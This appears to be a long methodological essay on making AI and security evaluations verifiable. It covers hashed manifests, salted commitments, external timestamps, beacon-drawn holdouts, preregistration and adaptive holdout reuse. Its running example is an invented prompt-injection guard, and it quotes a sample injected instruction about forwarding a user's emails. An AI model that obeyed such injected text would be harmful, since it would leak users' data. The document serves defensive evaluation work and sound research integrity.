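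The last step is to hash the manifest, which gives one 64-digit number for the whole evaluation. The scoring program calls `check` before doing anything else and stops if a file or library has changed. `check` doesn't compare the commit, because saving the manifest in the repository would create a new commit. The scorer should also parse the same bytes that it hashed, because a file could change if the scorer hashes it and then opens it again.

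The agent-security benchmark's repository includes a file of SHA-256 hashes for its 20 data files, its main configuration and some results, and a reader can verify them all with one command. This detects a damaged download or an accidental edit, but someone who deliberately changed a data file could also regenerate the hashes, and the command would then pass. The reader needs a copy of the final hash that the team can't edit, so `check` takes the published hash as a separate argument.

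### Corrections and the chain of freezes

A team will eventually find a mistake in its frozen files and have to change the manifest. Shen and Zhong give the most careful published account of how to handle this. In their scheme, each new freeze identifies the one it replaces. The manifest records the path, role, size and SHA-256 hash of every file that affects a verdict, along with the commit, the state of uncommitted changes, the platform, the library versions and a combined hash of the whole set.

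The `supersedes` field in the sketch does the same by holding the previous manifest's hash. If someone edits the first manifest after the team has issued a second, the first will no longer match the hash stored in the second. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later manifest, including the latest, whose hash readers may already have. The chain also helps a team that freezes its tests before writing the guard, because the first manifest can leave out the guard's two files and a later one can add them.

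A chain covers only the freezes a team chooses to include. The team could make two successors to the first manifest and publish the one it preferred, or start a new chain and never mention the old one.

Shen and Zhong's manifest also includes a rule for which defects the study may count in future results. Without a fixed rule, people who have seen the results can decide that an awkward defect doesn't count. Because the manifest is hashed, nobody can change the rule later without leaving evidence.

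The guard's team has the same problem with faulty test cases. It could write into the manifest that it will drop a case only if two people who haven't seen the guard's verdict agree that the label is wrong. The rule should also specify which cases those two people will review, since dropping faulty cases only from the guard's misses would still raise its score.

Shen and Zhong predicted that a comparison method, which checks each answer against an exact solution, would catch all 219 corrupted answers in one experiment. It caught 215, because they had defined the check over several versions of each problem but gave it only one. The repaired method caught all 219, and they report both runs. A reader can judge the repair, since the definition came first and the change doesn't favour their own method, which also caught 215.

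Each results file records the commit of the code that ran, whether there were uncommitted changes at the start, and the commit when the file was written, so an edit during a long run would probably show. A script then compares the numbers in the paper with the results files, which can catch copying errors that hashes can't.

### Tying results to the frozen files

A team can have an accurate manifest and still report results from the wrong data, for example by scoring some cases before a correction and the rest after it. Before scoring the test, Meng and colleagues hashed the data, prompts, model settings, grading code and the code that combined the scores. To prevent this error, they accepted a file of raw model outputs only if its recorded dataset hash matched the frozen one and its question identifiers were exactly those of the test.

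They needed both checks because their software can resume an interrupted run. A run that stopped after 900 of the 1,080 questions would have the right dataset hash, and only the identifiers would show that it was incomplete. When a software incompatibility affected part of a run, they discarded the partial output and started again from the first question. They also say not to combine results with different hashes in one ranking.

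For the guard, this means saving the manifest's hash and the case identifier with every verdict. The scorer would then produce totals only if all the hashes matched and each of the 200 held-out cases appeared exactly once. Without this check, if the guard crashed on five of 100 attacks and the scorer ignored them, the team would report 94 of 95.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, also hashed their predictions. They built a system that decides whether a language model should trust a retrieved document or its own knowledge when the two disagree. For each outside test, they recorded the system, the commands for every competing method, the data files, the scorer and their hypotheses in a file they call a lockbox, with SHA-256 hashes. They then ran the test once.

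Know2Guess's check is better at catching a mix-up in the data. The lockbox also makes it harder to redefine success, because it records in advance what the team expected. One of Pham and Tran's hypotheses was that their system would do at least as well as the best competing method. On one test with a Llama model, their system scored −29.1 and a competitor that ignores the documents scored −9.5, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Because they had written the hypothesis down before reading any output, they couldn't present beating the other competitors as their original goal.

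Pham and Tran print only the first 16 of the 64 digits of each hash, which is enough to detect accidents but weaker against a dishonest author. An ordinary computer can find two versions of a file whose hashes share their first 16 digits by trying about 4 billion variants, made for example by changing the spacing. Nothing suggests that they did this, but printing all 64 digits takes no extra effort and would remove the doubt.

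### Committing to a holdout that stays secret

A team may want to commit publicly to a holdout without publishing the cases, because attacks posted online can end up in the training data of the models it later tests. It can publish a hash of the file, but the hash hides the contents only if nobody can guess them.

Suppose the invented team holds out four of its 20 templates and publishes the hash of the file that lists their numbers. There are only 4,845 ways to choose four templates from 20, so anyone who knows the file's format can identify the held-out ones by hashing every possible list, which takes well under a second. A separate hash of each case's label would be even easier to reverse, since there are only two labels to try.

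The solution is a salt, a long random value that the team adds to the file before hashing. With 32 random bytes in front of the list, a guesser would have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible. After the evaluation, the team publishes the file and the salt, and readers check that together they give the published hash. If the team loses the salt, nobody can do this check. If the team expects to reveal some cases early, perhaps to an auditor, each case needs its own salt, because revealing one case with a shared salt would let people guess the labels of the rest.

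A salted hash keeps the holdout secret from outsiders, but team members can still open the file. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) used encryption to keep themselves from looking at the labels early. They studied whether language models should revise their answers when their confidence falls below a threshold. Their program encrypted the labels of the held-out half as soon as it generated them, chose the threshold on the other half, and decrypted the labels only after fixing that choice. Only one combination of model and task looked even marginally worth revising, and it gained almost nothing on the held-out half.

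Chen and colleagues call encryption a procedural safeguard against the temptation to peek, which seems right. Their questions came from public benchmarks, so the answers were never really secret. Encryption also didn't prevent changes to the rest of the study. After an early audit, they rewrote the prompts and added a rule excluding combinations with too many unreadable answers. They acknowledge that designing this rule after seeing failures weakens everything that depends on it.

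The guard's team would have to encrypt the text of the test cases as well as the labels, because anyone who reads "forward the user's emails to this address" can work out the label. Someone who doesn't tune the guard should hold the key, and the scoring job should decrypt the cases in memory. Publishing a salted hash of the original file would also help, because with some encryption methods a person can construct a file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys.

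*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which tests AI agents on 41 kinds of electrical engineering problem, generates its held-out cases instead of storing them. Its public generator takes a public case and redraws its numbers, such as network parameters or loads, using a private seed (the starting value that determines a program's random choices). It keeps a case only if a reference solver can solve it, the evaluator accepts the solution, and no small change to that solution scores higher. Outsiders can inspect how the generator makes the cases without knowing which ones it made.

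In a trial, Trashchenkov generated eight variants of each kind of problem, and the reference solver solved all 328. For 40 of the kinds, all eight variants were different. In the other kind, the agent has to locate a fault in a network, and the eight variants included only four different cases because there are few possible locations. A secret offers little protection when someone can write out every possibility, as with the short list of templates.

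A private seed also has to be hard to guess. Meng and colleagues used 20260820 and Chen and colleagues used 2026, which did no harm because they published both seeds. But a century has fewer than 40,000 dates, so a date would be a poor private seed. A random 32-byte seed needs no salt, and an operator who publishes its hash in advance can't switch seeds after seeing how the systems score.

Trashchenkov notes that a seed can't be reused for held-out tests once anyone discloses the round. Results for individual cases also reveal answers, so the benchmark publishes only summaries of held-out runs. In the guard team's case, a new seed would hide the new names and wordings but wouldn't add any templates.

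| Method | Published before scoring | Kept secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | Hash of the salt and file together | The salt and the file | The authors still know the cases |
| Encrypted cases | The encrypted file and a salted hash of the original | The key | Whoever holds the key can look |
| Public generator, private seed | The generator and the seed's hash | The seed | New cases follow the old patterns |

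### What a matching hash leaves open

If a reader hashes the holdout file and gets the published 64 digits, the match proves only that the file contains the same bytes that the team hashed. The reader can be practically certain of this without trusting anyone on the team, so hashing is worth the small effort.

A hash doesn't show when the team wrote the file. A manifest can include a time, but the program takes it from the computer's clock, which the user can change. The hash also doesn't show whether anyone read the file, since reading doesn't change the bytes. An engineer could study the 100 held-out attacks while writing rules for the guard, and `check` would still pass.

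A hash also doesn't measure the quality of the cases. Two hundred attacks from 20 templates can be hashed as easily as 200 unrelated ones. Meng and colleagues hashed nearly everything, then tested their own benchmark by training a simple classifier to separate unanswerable questions, which models should decline to answer, from the rest. The classifier reads only short runs of letters and words, yet its AUROC on the held-out questions was 0.98. A model could therefore do well on the unanswerable questions by recognising how the benchmark's program phrases them, and Meng and colleagues treat the result as a warning about what their scores mean.

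Freezing a scorer also freezes its mistakes. After seeing results from their third lockbox, Pham and Tran found that their locked scorer read only the first part of answers given as lists. This barely affected most methods, but a plain language model often answered in lists. It scored −70.2 under the locked scorer and −40.2 under a corrected one. Their own system scored about −29 under both, so the locked scorer would have given it a lead of 41 points instead of 11. They report both scores and say that they made the correction after seeing the results. Here, using the locked scorer without comment would have been more misleading than correcting it.

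A reader can't tell from one manifest how many others the team made. Suppose the finished guard blocks 188 of the 200 attacks in the invented suite, or 94%. The team draws ten random splits, builds a manifest for each and scores the guard on all ten holdouts. The guard would score 97% or better on a single random holdout about 7% of the time, but its best score across the ten would be that high about half the time. If the team publishes the manifest for the best-scoring holdout and deletes the other nine, every hash will still match. Pham and Tran list three lockboxes, including one with a scoring rule they later judged too lenient and one in which an earlier version of their system failed. Readers know about the first two only because Pham and Tran disclosed them.

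A passing check can also give false reassurance when both sides of the comparison have the same origin, as in Meiklejohn's song-recognition project. The project's check compared a fixed value in a manifest with one recalculated from a cached baseline, but both came from the same contaminated computation. Meiklejohn concludes that the check proved consistency but not independence. He adds that coding agents make this mistake easy because they can quickly produce a hash, a manifest, a script that recalculates everything and a report with no errors, all from one source.

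Suppose the guard's team stores "94 of 100" in the manifest, and a script later checks the figure by reading the guard's saved verdicts. If the team had accidentally leaked phrases from the holdout into the guard's rules before those verdicts were produced, the script would still confirm 94. Deleting the saved verdicts and rerunning the guard would be a better check, because it would detect a stale or altered cache, but it would also give 94, since the leaked phrases are still in the rules.

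Trashchenkov found a similar problem in a benchmark's answers. The programs that solved and graded the reference problems shared a function, so the benchmark's self-checks passed even though that function contained an off-by-one error. On one held-out case, three AI agents all correctly named the same faulty section of a power network, but the grader marked them wrong because the function wrongly predicted that a fault indicator would register a current.

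Hashing both programs would have preserved the error. Trashchenkov now compares some graders with answers people worked out by hand from the governing formulas, but so far for only three of the 41 kinds of problem. The closest equivalent for the guard would be labels from someone who has never seen its rules.

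## Showing that the tests were frozen before the system was built

A matching hash shows that a team scored the same files it froze, but not when it froze them. Many teams would like to claim a pre-implementation freeze, meaning that they fixed the tests before writing any of the system, because this rules out picking cases that the system was already known to handle well. A team can make such a freeze quickly and still be unable to prove to outsiders that it did.

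### What a timestamp shows

An outside timestamp is a record, kept by someone the team doesn't control, that a hash existed by a certain time. A timestamping service, for example, signs a hash together with the current time. The team can also record the hash in a public blockchain or include it in a plan deposited with a research registry.

A timestamp gives the latest date on which someone could have written the file. Suppose a service signed the hash of the invented team's 400 cases on 2 March. The cases existed by then and may be much older. To show that they came before the guard, the team also needs evidence that it built the guard after 2 March.

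A file can't prove that no version of the guard existed before 2 March, because that claim covers every laptop, server and notebook the team used. If the timestamping service signed the guard's hash on 1 June, the guard existed by then, but the team could have written it in January. A public repository that was empty on 2 March shows only that the code wasn't in that repository. If the team pasted a newspaper headline from 3 March into the guard's source, that would prove that somebody saved that copy on or after 3 March, but the rest of the file could be years old.

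A team can prove slightly more if its guard has a trained component. It could start the training from a random number that a public source released on 3 March. Anyone who repeated the training from that number and got the same weights would know that the weights were trained no earlier than 3 March. But the team could have trained twenty versions before then, learned from them which settings do well on the tests, and deleted those versions.

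Other evidence can make it more plausible that work on the system began after the tests were frozen. If the guard depends on a language model that its vendor released in April, this version of the guard can't be older than April, though a prototype on another model could be. A client who received the test files before signing the development contract can confirm the order of those two events. A repository showing months of small changes and false starts is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a coding agent could probably forge a convincing one quickly.

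The team also has to say what counts as the system. If a company sold an earlier guard, or an author had already sketched the phrase lists, part of the system existed before the tests, regardless of the dates on the files.

### Why Git dates are weak evidence

Most of the freezes described below rely on Git. Each commit carries two dates, one for when the author made the change and one for when someone saved it in its present form. Git takes both from the computer's clock unless the user sets them. This command, run on any day, creates a commit dated 2 March:

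```bash
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="2026-03-02T09:00:00" \
GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="2026-03-02T09:00:00" \
git commit -m "Freeze test set"
```

Teams usually mark a frozen version with a tag, but a tag doesn't prove when the tests were frozen, because anyone who controls the repository can move it to a different commit. A signature on a commit identifies who held the signing key but doesn't prove when they used it.

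The order of commits is more reliable than their dates. Each commit contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can make the later commit first. But a team that has already finished the guard can still commit the tests first, either in a new repository or by rewriting the history of an existing one. Rewriting changes the commits' identifiers, but only someone with an older copy would notice.

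Pushing commits to a public host during the work would help, because the host records when each push arrived and outsiders may keep copies. Many research teams instead work in private and, when the paper is ready, publish a clean repository whose first commit contains the tests, the system and the results. This isn't suspicious in itself, and there are good reasons for it, such as removing passwords from the history, but it gives readers only one date for everything.

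### Tests that change along with the system

A single freeze date also doesn't fit the way many suites are developed. Developers find a gap in the system, write a case for it and then close the gap, so the tests and the system grow together, as AgentTrust's rules and scenarios did. The oldest cases may be older than most of the rules, but the newest cases are not, so "the tests came first" is true only for some cases and some rules.

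A team with a trustworthy history could date each case separately and score an old version of the guard only on cases the team added later. Those cases weren't in the suite when the team wrote that version, but the authors may already have had them in mind. When they wrote the cases, they also knew what that version could do.

Repairing tests after the freeze causes a similar problem. Suppose the invented team freezes its 100 held-out attacks, then finds and corrects 4 malformed ones. The guard blocks 94 attacks, including the 4 corrected ones, but the team has scored a different set from the one it froze. It can report that the guard blocked 90 of the 96 attacks it did not change, or 93.8%. If the guard missed all 4 in their original form, its score on the frozen set was 90%. The difference is small here, but a reader who sees only "94% on a frozen holdout" can't tell whether the team corrected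 4 cases or 40.

### The order a team can prove

It is much easier to prove the reverse order, that the team finished the guard before selecting the test cases. The team gets an outside timestamp for the finished guard, then selects the test cases using a random number that nobody knew until after that timestamp. Readers can then confirm the order without trusting the team's own records.

The random number has to come from a public source that the team can't influence, such as a randomness beacon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute, and drand is a network in which several organisations produce each value jointly. A national lottery draw would also work.

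The invented team could proceed as follows:

1. On Monday 2 March, it puts the guard, its settings, the scoring program, a pool of candidate templates and the drawing rule into a manifest, and gets an outside timestamp for the manifest's hash.
2. In the same manifest, it names the random value it will use, such as the first one that the beacon publishes after noon on Friday 6 March.
3. On Friday, it draws the templates, scores the guard on them once, and publishes the result with everything a reader needs to repeat the draw.

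The drawing rule can be very short:

```python
import hashlib

def draw(template_ids, beacon_value, n):
    def rank(template_id):
        text = f"{beacon_value}:{template_id}"
        return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
    return sorted(template_ids, key=rank)[:n]
```

The function hashes each template's name together with the beacon value, sorts the templates by hash and takes the first *n*. It doesn't use a programming language's built-in random-number generator, which can change between versions, so a reader will get the same templates years later.

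It helps to leave a few days between the timestamp and the random value because some timestamps are imprecise. The dates on blockchain entries, for example, can be off by an hour or two.

Naming the beacon value in advance matters more. Suppose the guard catches 48 of the 60 templates in the pool, or 80%. In a fair draw of 20 templates, the guard would catch 19 or more about 3.7% of the time. If the team could choose any value the beacon published during one hour, it would have 60 draws to pick from, and the chance that at least one looked that good would be about 90%. A private seed has the same weakness even if the operator publishes its hash beforehand, because the operator can try many seeds before committing to one.

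The random value prevents the team from choosing which 20 cases count or fitting the guard to those 20 in particular. But authors who wrote the pool can still fit the guard to all 60 templates, and authors who know a generator can fit it to the generator's patterns. A larger pool helps only if the authors can't fit the guard to all of it, and a pool they have never seen would help more.

The team could also register several guards and publish only the best, or abandon a bad draw and register again. A service that signs hashes without publishing them wouldn't reveal this, but a public registry that lists entries under the team's name would make abandoned attempts easier to find.

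### Freezes that rest on the team's word

Published projects rarely provide this much evidence. Several of them describe what they lack, so their claims are easier to judge than most.

*Held-Out Fixtures* (2026) explains why harness-bench, a small pilot comparison of five programs that wrap the same frozen language model, has no held-out tests. The developer uses all five test tasks, called fixtures, both to build the programs and to produce the final results. A Git tag marks the point when the programs are frozen, and the benchmark software will not rerun a program edited after that. The developer describes this tag as the only protection against looking at a result, patching a program and running it again.

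The tag restricts only what happens after the freeze. Before the freeze, the developer could run every task as often as needed, so the results are scores on development data. The planned article will therefore make claims only about how the five programs compared on those five tasks.

The developer argues that holding out one or two of the five tasks would shrink an already small development set without adding much credibility, and the arithmetic supports this. If each task is pass or fail, the formula for the invented team's held-out templates gives an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate of a program that passed two held-out tasks. But this also counts against the project's plan for a later version, which would hold out 2 of 40 tasks and might then support claims about new tasks, because two held-out tasks give the same weak bound whether the suite has 5 tasks or 40.

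Chen and colleagues froze a design document under a Git tag before they ran any real models, but they never posted it. Results from the first 16 combinations of model and task then led them to hypothesize that when a model revises its answer, much of the apparent gain comes from the scoring program being able to read the new answer, not from better reasoning. They specified new tests in a dated amendment under a second tag before they had completed the runs it covered, so they could have seen partial results before writing it.

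They acknowledge that some of the data they kept predate the amendment, and that they later repaired a program that read answers in one of the checks. They conclude that the project was "not formally preregistered" and describe the later tests as "specification-before-data evidence". This seems about right, but the names of both tags begin with "prereg", so someone who browsed the repository without reading the paper could easily think the plan had been public.

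Gromov and Evdokimov (2026), in *Direct cognition problem*, did more to restrict their own access. Their program builds a library of proved statements in logic, and they tested whether choosing some of its rules adaptively would help it cover more theorems from an outside collection. From 1,374 published theorems, they removed 402 that matched their earlier development set and 9 that their program couldn't represent, leaving 963. Before the search began, they froze the theorems, the code, the random seeds and the rule for deciding whether the adaptive method won. The search programs couldn't see the theorems, and the evaluation program opened them only after checking a hash for each of the 16 completed blocks of runs.

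Gromov and Evdokimov say that their seal is local and doesn't provide "an externally registered or authenticated timestamp". They also say that their software enforces the separation, but the operating system would not have stopped a person from opening the files. An outside date for the collection would have shown little, since other people had already published the theorems. A reader mainly needs to know whether anyone looked at the theorems while designing the method, and only Gromov and Evdokimov can answer that.

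Their result makes the account more believable, because a team falsely claiming a freeze would have little reason to make up a rule that its own method failed. The rule required the adaptive method to cover, on average, at least one more theorem than each alternative. The actual advantage was between 0.06 and 0.16, and they reported that the method had failed the test.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrail probes, which are similar to the invented guard. These small classifiers use a language model's internal activations to flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then measured how that rate changed when the underlying model was updated. They write that "registered" in their paper means committed as a dated entry to their own repository, not filed with a public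 registry. Their registry has 137 entries, 107 of which contain a prediction.

Some of the registered entries were written after the results they concern. The entry about how a repair would behave is one of these, so the paper labels its result "descriptive" and doesn't count it as a successful prediction. The cut-offs that define a damaged threshold were also set after the first scores were known. The number of registered entries alone doesn't show this, but the paper labels each result separately.

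Early and late tests are hard to compare because cases that a team adds later often differ from the earlier ones in more than their date, as Shire and Kim's two phases show. They chose the first phase's model updates before they had any registered selection rule, and say that no surviving written rule would produce that list. In 8 of its 9 cases, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled. For the second phase, a registered rule picked the updates before any evaluation scores for that phase existed, and the share doubled or halved in only 3 of 9 cases. The early list may have favoured dramatic cases, but the difference can't be attributed to the selection rule, because the second phase also used different kinds of updates and a different input format. Shire and Kim say it can't be attributed to the kind of update either.

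### A plan registered outside the team

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used an outside registry. The study took 500 recorded discussions of small groups trying to solve a logic puzzle and replaced the people with language-model agents that started from the participants' initial answers, to test whether the simulated groups would agree as often as the real ones. A fixed rule based on a hash of each group's identifier assigned 400 groups to calibration and 100 to the final test. On 4 July 2026, Shao registered the study on the Open Science Framework, where researchers deposit dated plans, and included the hashes of both lists of groups.

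A reader can check the registration date with the site and check that the 100 groups are the ones on the registered list. Shao's own records, not the registration, are the source for two later dates. Shao changed one comparison on 7 July, because the plan contradicted itself about which human figures to use, and first saw the held-out results on 8 July. The human discussions had also been public since 2023, so only the behavior of the simulated groups was still unknown.

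Shao lists five departures from the plan, the most important of which concerns the headline number. The registered test compared all 100 groups and found that simulated groups reached full agreement 62 to 72 percentage points more often than human groups, depending on the model's mode. After seeing the results, Shao emphasised a comparison restricted to the 45 groups in which everyone had spoken, because a silent participant's old answer can prevent a human group from counting as unanimous. The gap in this comparison was 34 to 44 points.

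The registration lets readers see that the new headline result is about half as large as the planned one and points in the same direction. Without it, they could have suspected that Shao picked the 45 groups because they gave a good result. Shao still chose the restriction after seeing the results, and calls it a sensitivity estimate rather than a confirmation.

### Amendments and previews

Amendments are easier to accept when the reason for them couldn't have depended on the score. Gromov and Evdokimov's first run failed because of a fault in the code that imported rules into the library. Before scoring any theorems, they fixed the fault, drew new random seeds and discarded the four blocks that had finished. They kept the theorems, the hypothesis and the success rule. Their paper lists what changed and what didn't, so readers can judge whether the fix could have favoured the adaptive method.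 However, the claim that no theorem had been scored rests on their own record.

A team can also decide beforehand what it will do if something goes wrong. Shire and Kim registered a rule that two types of graphics processor had to produce nearly identical activations. The check failed, so they recomputed the affected runs on one type of processor, as the rule required. None of their registered verdicts changed. The guard's team could write similar rules for a crashed run or a model that its vendor withdraws halfway through.

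Previews are harder to detect. A preview is a run that a team makes before the registered one, often just to check that the software works. If the team registers its plan after the preview, the timestamp will be genuine but won't show that the preview took place.

Previews can be harmless or useful. Shao's preview before the main study showed that language models solve the puzzle far better than people do, even when the cards are reworded, so the study made each agent start from a real participant's answer. Gromov and Evdokimov ran their technical checks only on the older development set, which is the simplest way to test the software without learning about the final cases.

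A team can inflate its score by previewing part of the holdout and then excluding the cases it saw. Suppose the invented team runs its guard on 10 of the 100 held-out attacks to check the scorer, and the guard misses 4. The team then excludes those 10 because it has already seen them, and registers the other 90. The guard blocks 88 of them, or 97.8%, compared with 94% on all 100. The exclusion is fair if the team decided on it before the preview, but it inflates the score if the team would have kept the cases after a good result. The team should report how many cases it previewed, what it changed afterwards and what the score is with those cases included.

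### Choosing a claim that the evidence supports

The table lists claims a team might make, with the evidence and suggested wording for each. The dates and figures in the wording are invented. The claims run roughly from most to least ambitious, although a reader can check the claim about drawn cases more fully than the one above it.

| Claim | What a reader should be able to check | Wording |
|---|---|---|
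| Tests frozen and registered outside before the system existed, as far as the record shows | An outside timestamp on the tests; a development history, public from the start, that begins later; a statement about prototypes | "We registered the tests' hash on 2 March and know of no guard code from before 9 March. We can't prove that there was none." |
| Cases drawn after the system was fixed | An outside timestamp on the system, the pool and the drawing rule; a later public random value that the team named in advance | "We registered the guard on 2 March and drew the cases with a public random value from 6 March. We wrote the pool ourselves." |
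| Tests and scoring rule registered outside before the final run | An outside timestamp; a list of departures from the plan | "The guard already existed when we registered the tests on 2 March. We scored it on 9 March." |
| Tests frozen on the team's own record | Hashes, tags and a dated plan; who controlled them | "We froze the tests in our own repository on 2 March. Nobody outside the team can confirm the date." |
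| Tests frozen, then changed | Both versions, and the score on the unchanged cases | "We corrected 4 of the 100 attacks after the freeze. The guard blocked 90 of the other 96." |
| Development data | No evidence about dates | "We used all of these cases while building the guard. The score doesn't estimate performance on new attacks." |

Different parts of one evaluation can support different claims. A team may have registered its test cases externally, frozen its scoring rule only in its own repository, and chosen its threshold after seeing the results. The reported score depends on all three, so the team's main claim should be no stronger than the weakest of them supports. Shao could claim outside registration for the comparison of all 100 groups, but not for the headline figure.

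The phrase "as far as the record shows" matters in the strongest claim because, without it, the sentence asserts that no earlier version of the system existed anywhere. The team may know that, but a reader can't. An author who is uncomfortable with the phrase can leave out the claim that the system didn't exist yet and just give the two dates.

### Whether a weak freeze is worth reporting

People disagree about whether a freeze that outsiders can't verify should count as evidence. *Held-Out Fixtures* expects readers' confidence to come mostly from the freeze tag, the viewer for inspecting runs and the open code, and argues that a small held-out set would add little. A sceptic would answer that a tag the developer can move is no better evidence than the developer's word, and that calling it "tamper-evident" overstates its value.

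The sceptic is right about deliberate deception, since anyone prepared to lie about a result can change a date in seconds. But a team is probably more likely to mislead itself, by forgetting which cases it added after a failure or which prediction it made before seeing the data. A dated record in the team's own repository helps with that, because without one, authors can easily come to believe that they expected whatever they found. For their claim about repairs, Shire and Kim list 23 registry entries, of which 12 held, 8 did not and 3 had no verdict.

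The sceptic's better argument is about vocabulary. Shire and Kim's abstract refers to a "registered second phase", and many readers will assume a public registry until they reach the definition in the methods section. Words like "registered", "sealed" and "frozen" have a stronger meaning in fields with public registries, and hurried readers will assume that meaning. Authors can prevent this by saying in the same sentence who controlled the record. Writing "frozen in our own repository" instead of "frozen" adds only four words.

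How much weight to give weak evidence of a freeze therefore depends on who reports it. Readers can reasonably give it some weight in a pilot study whose author gains little from a high score, but very little when a company is using the score to sell a guard. Getting an outside timestamp takes minutes, so a new project that relies only on its own tags should explain why.

A team with only weak evidence that it froze its tests first can't strengthen that evidence afterwards. A timestamp obtained today shows that the files existed today and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show whether the team wrote the tests before the guard. The team can still register the guard as it now stands, then draw new test cases using a random value generated after registration.

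## Counting the looks at the holdout

A freshly drawn holdout gives the guard's team one clean score, but teams usually then change the guard and run the same cases again. A look is one occasion when someone who can still change the system learns a holdout result. After a look, the next version depends partly on which of those cases the guard happened to catch, so later scores on them tend to be too high. Each look therefore makes the holdout less reliable, and the more a look reveals, the larger the effect.

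### The best of twenty equal guards

Suppose the invented team builds 20 variants of its guard, each of which would block 90% of attacks in use. It scores them all on the 100 held-out attacks and keeps the one with the highest score. Luck typically moves each score about 3 points up or down, and because the variants are equally good, the highest score goes to the luckiest. If the variants' misses are independent, the best score will average about 95.2%, but the chosen guard will still block only 90% of new attacks.

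Let *F*(*m*) be the binomial chance that one variant misses at most *m* attacks. The chance that all 20 miss more than *m* is (1 − *F*(*m*))^20. Adding up these chances for every *m* from 0 upward gives 4.83, the expected number of misses for the best variant.

```python
from math import comb

def expected_best(n, recall, variants):
    miss, cdf, fewest = 1 - recall, 0.0, 0.0
    for m in range(n + 1):
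        cdf += comb(n, m) * miss**m * recall**(n - m)
        fewest += (1 - cdf) ** variants
    return 1 - fewest / n

expected_best(100, 0.9, 20)     # 0.952
```

One such variant would score 94% or better only about 12% of the time. The best of 20 would do so about 92% of the time, so a reader who sees "94%" needs to know how many variants the team scored. *NitiBench+*, a benchmark of Thai legal questions (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The audit found that providers had tested dozens of private variants and published the best.

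Real variants of one guard usually share most of their rules, which reduces the effect. If all 20 missed the same ten attacks, every score would be 90% and choosing the best would not inflate the result. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured something close to both extremes by training the same model many times with different random seeds and reporting the best score. Logistic regression gave the same score every time, so the gain was zero. Random forests vary with the seed, and their average gain in AUC was 0.012 with 5 seeds and 0.026 with 100.

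### A margin for variants fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true value. For one guard and *n* independent attacks, the chance that measured recall is off by *t* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). If the team scores *k* guards, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most *k* times as large, or 2*k*e^(−2*nt*²). Setting this equal to *d*, the chance of error the team accepts, and solving for *t* gives the margin:

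*t* = √( ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

With 100 attacks and *d* = 0.05, the margin is 13.6 points for one look and 18.3 points for 20 variants. The table also shows the average best score among independent variants that each have a true recall of 90%.

| Variants fixed in advance | Average best score on 100 attacks | Margin with 100 attacks | Margin with 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 13.6 points | 4.3 points |
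| 5 | 93.4% | 16.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 95.2% | 18.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 96.7% | 20.4 points | 6.4 points |

The margin grows slowly with the number of variants, *k*, because *k* appears inside a logarithm. A team that scores 20 guards and reports 94% for the best can say with 95% confidence that this guard's true recall is above 75.7%. This bound is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any true recall. For a single look, the exact binomial interval around 94 of 100 runs from 87.4% to 97.8%.

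The formula also understates the margin because it treats the attacks as independent. If the guard handled all variants of a template alike, the 100 attacks would count as about 20 independent ones, and the margin for 20 guards would be 41 points.

### Choices that depend on earlier results

Most teams score one guard, see that it blocked, say, 88 attacks, add some rules and score it again, rather than writing down 20 guards before scoring any. The margin above doesn't cover this, because a different first score would have led to a different second guard. The bound has to cover every guard the team might have built, which is far more than 20.

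Suppose the scorer reports only whether a new version beat the best one so far. The first guard is fixed, but there are two possible second guards, depending on the answer, then four possible third guards, and so on, for a total of about a million over 20 looks. Setting *k* to a million gives a margin of 29.6 points. If the scorer instead reports the number of attacks blocked, each answer can take 101 values, and counting the same way gives a margin of 67.6 points. A reported recall of 94% would then show only that true recall is above 26%.

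These are worst cases, since no team would respond differently to every possible score. But the form of the answer matters, because a yes or no carries at most one bit, a total out of 100 carries up to 6.7 bits, and a list of which of the 100 attacks the guard missed carries up to 100 bits.

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain that if an analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the analyst simply averages over the same data each time, that number can grow in proportion to the number of questions. They call this dependence on earlier answers the "garden of forking paths", a phrase from the statisticians Gelman and Loken.

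The same researchers simulated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). They generated 20,000 rows of random numbers with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%, and split the rows evenly into training data and a holdout. A simulated analyst picked the variables that correlated best with the label in training, kept those whose holdout correlation had the same sign and was also large enough, and combined them into a simple classifier. When the analyst started from 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. That error is about nine times the Hoeffding margin for one look at 10,000 cases, which is 1.4 points. It arose because the classifier combined many variables that each matched the holdout labels slightly by chance.

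### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which reveals as little about the holdout as it can. The analyst can study the training data (for the guard, the tuning split) freely, but can ask about the holdout only through the program. Each question is a function that gives every case a value from 0 to 1, for example, 1 if the guard handled it correctly and 0 if not.

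The operator sets a threshold *T*, a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*. The program adds random noise to *T*, and then handles each question as follows:

1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. It calculates the average on the tuning split and the average on the holdout.
3. It compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise for this comparison.
4. If the gap is within the threshold, it returns the tuning average.
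5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus a little noise, takes one off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 2*σ* for the threshold, 4*σ* for each comparison and *σ* for a returned score.

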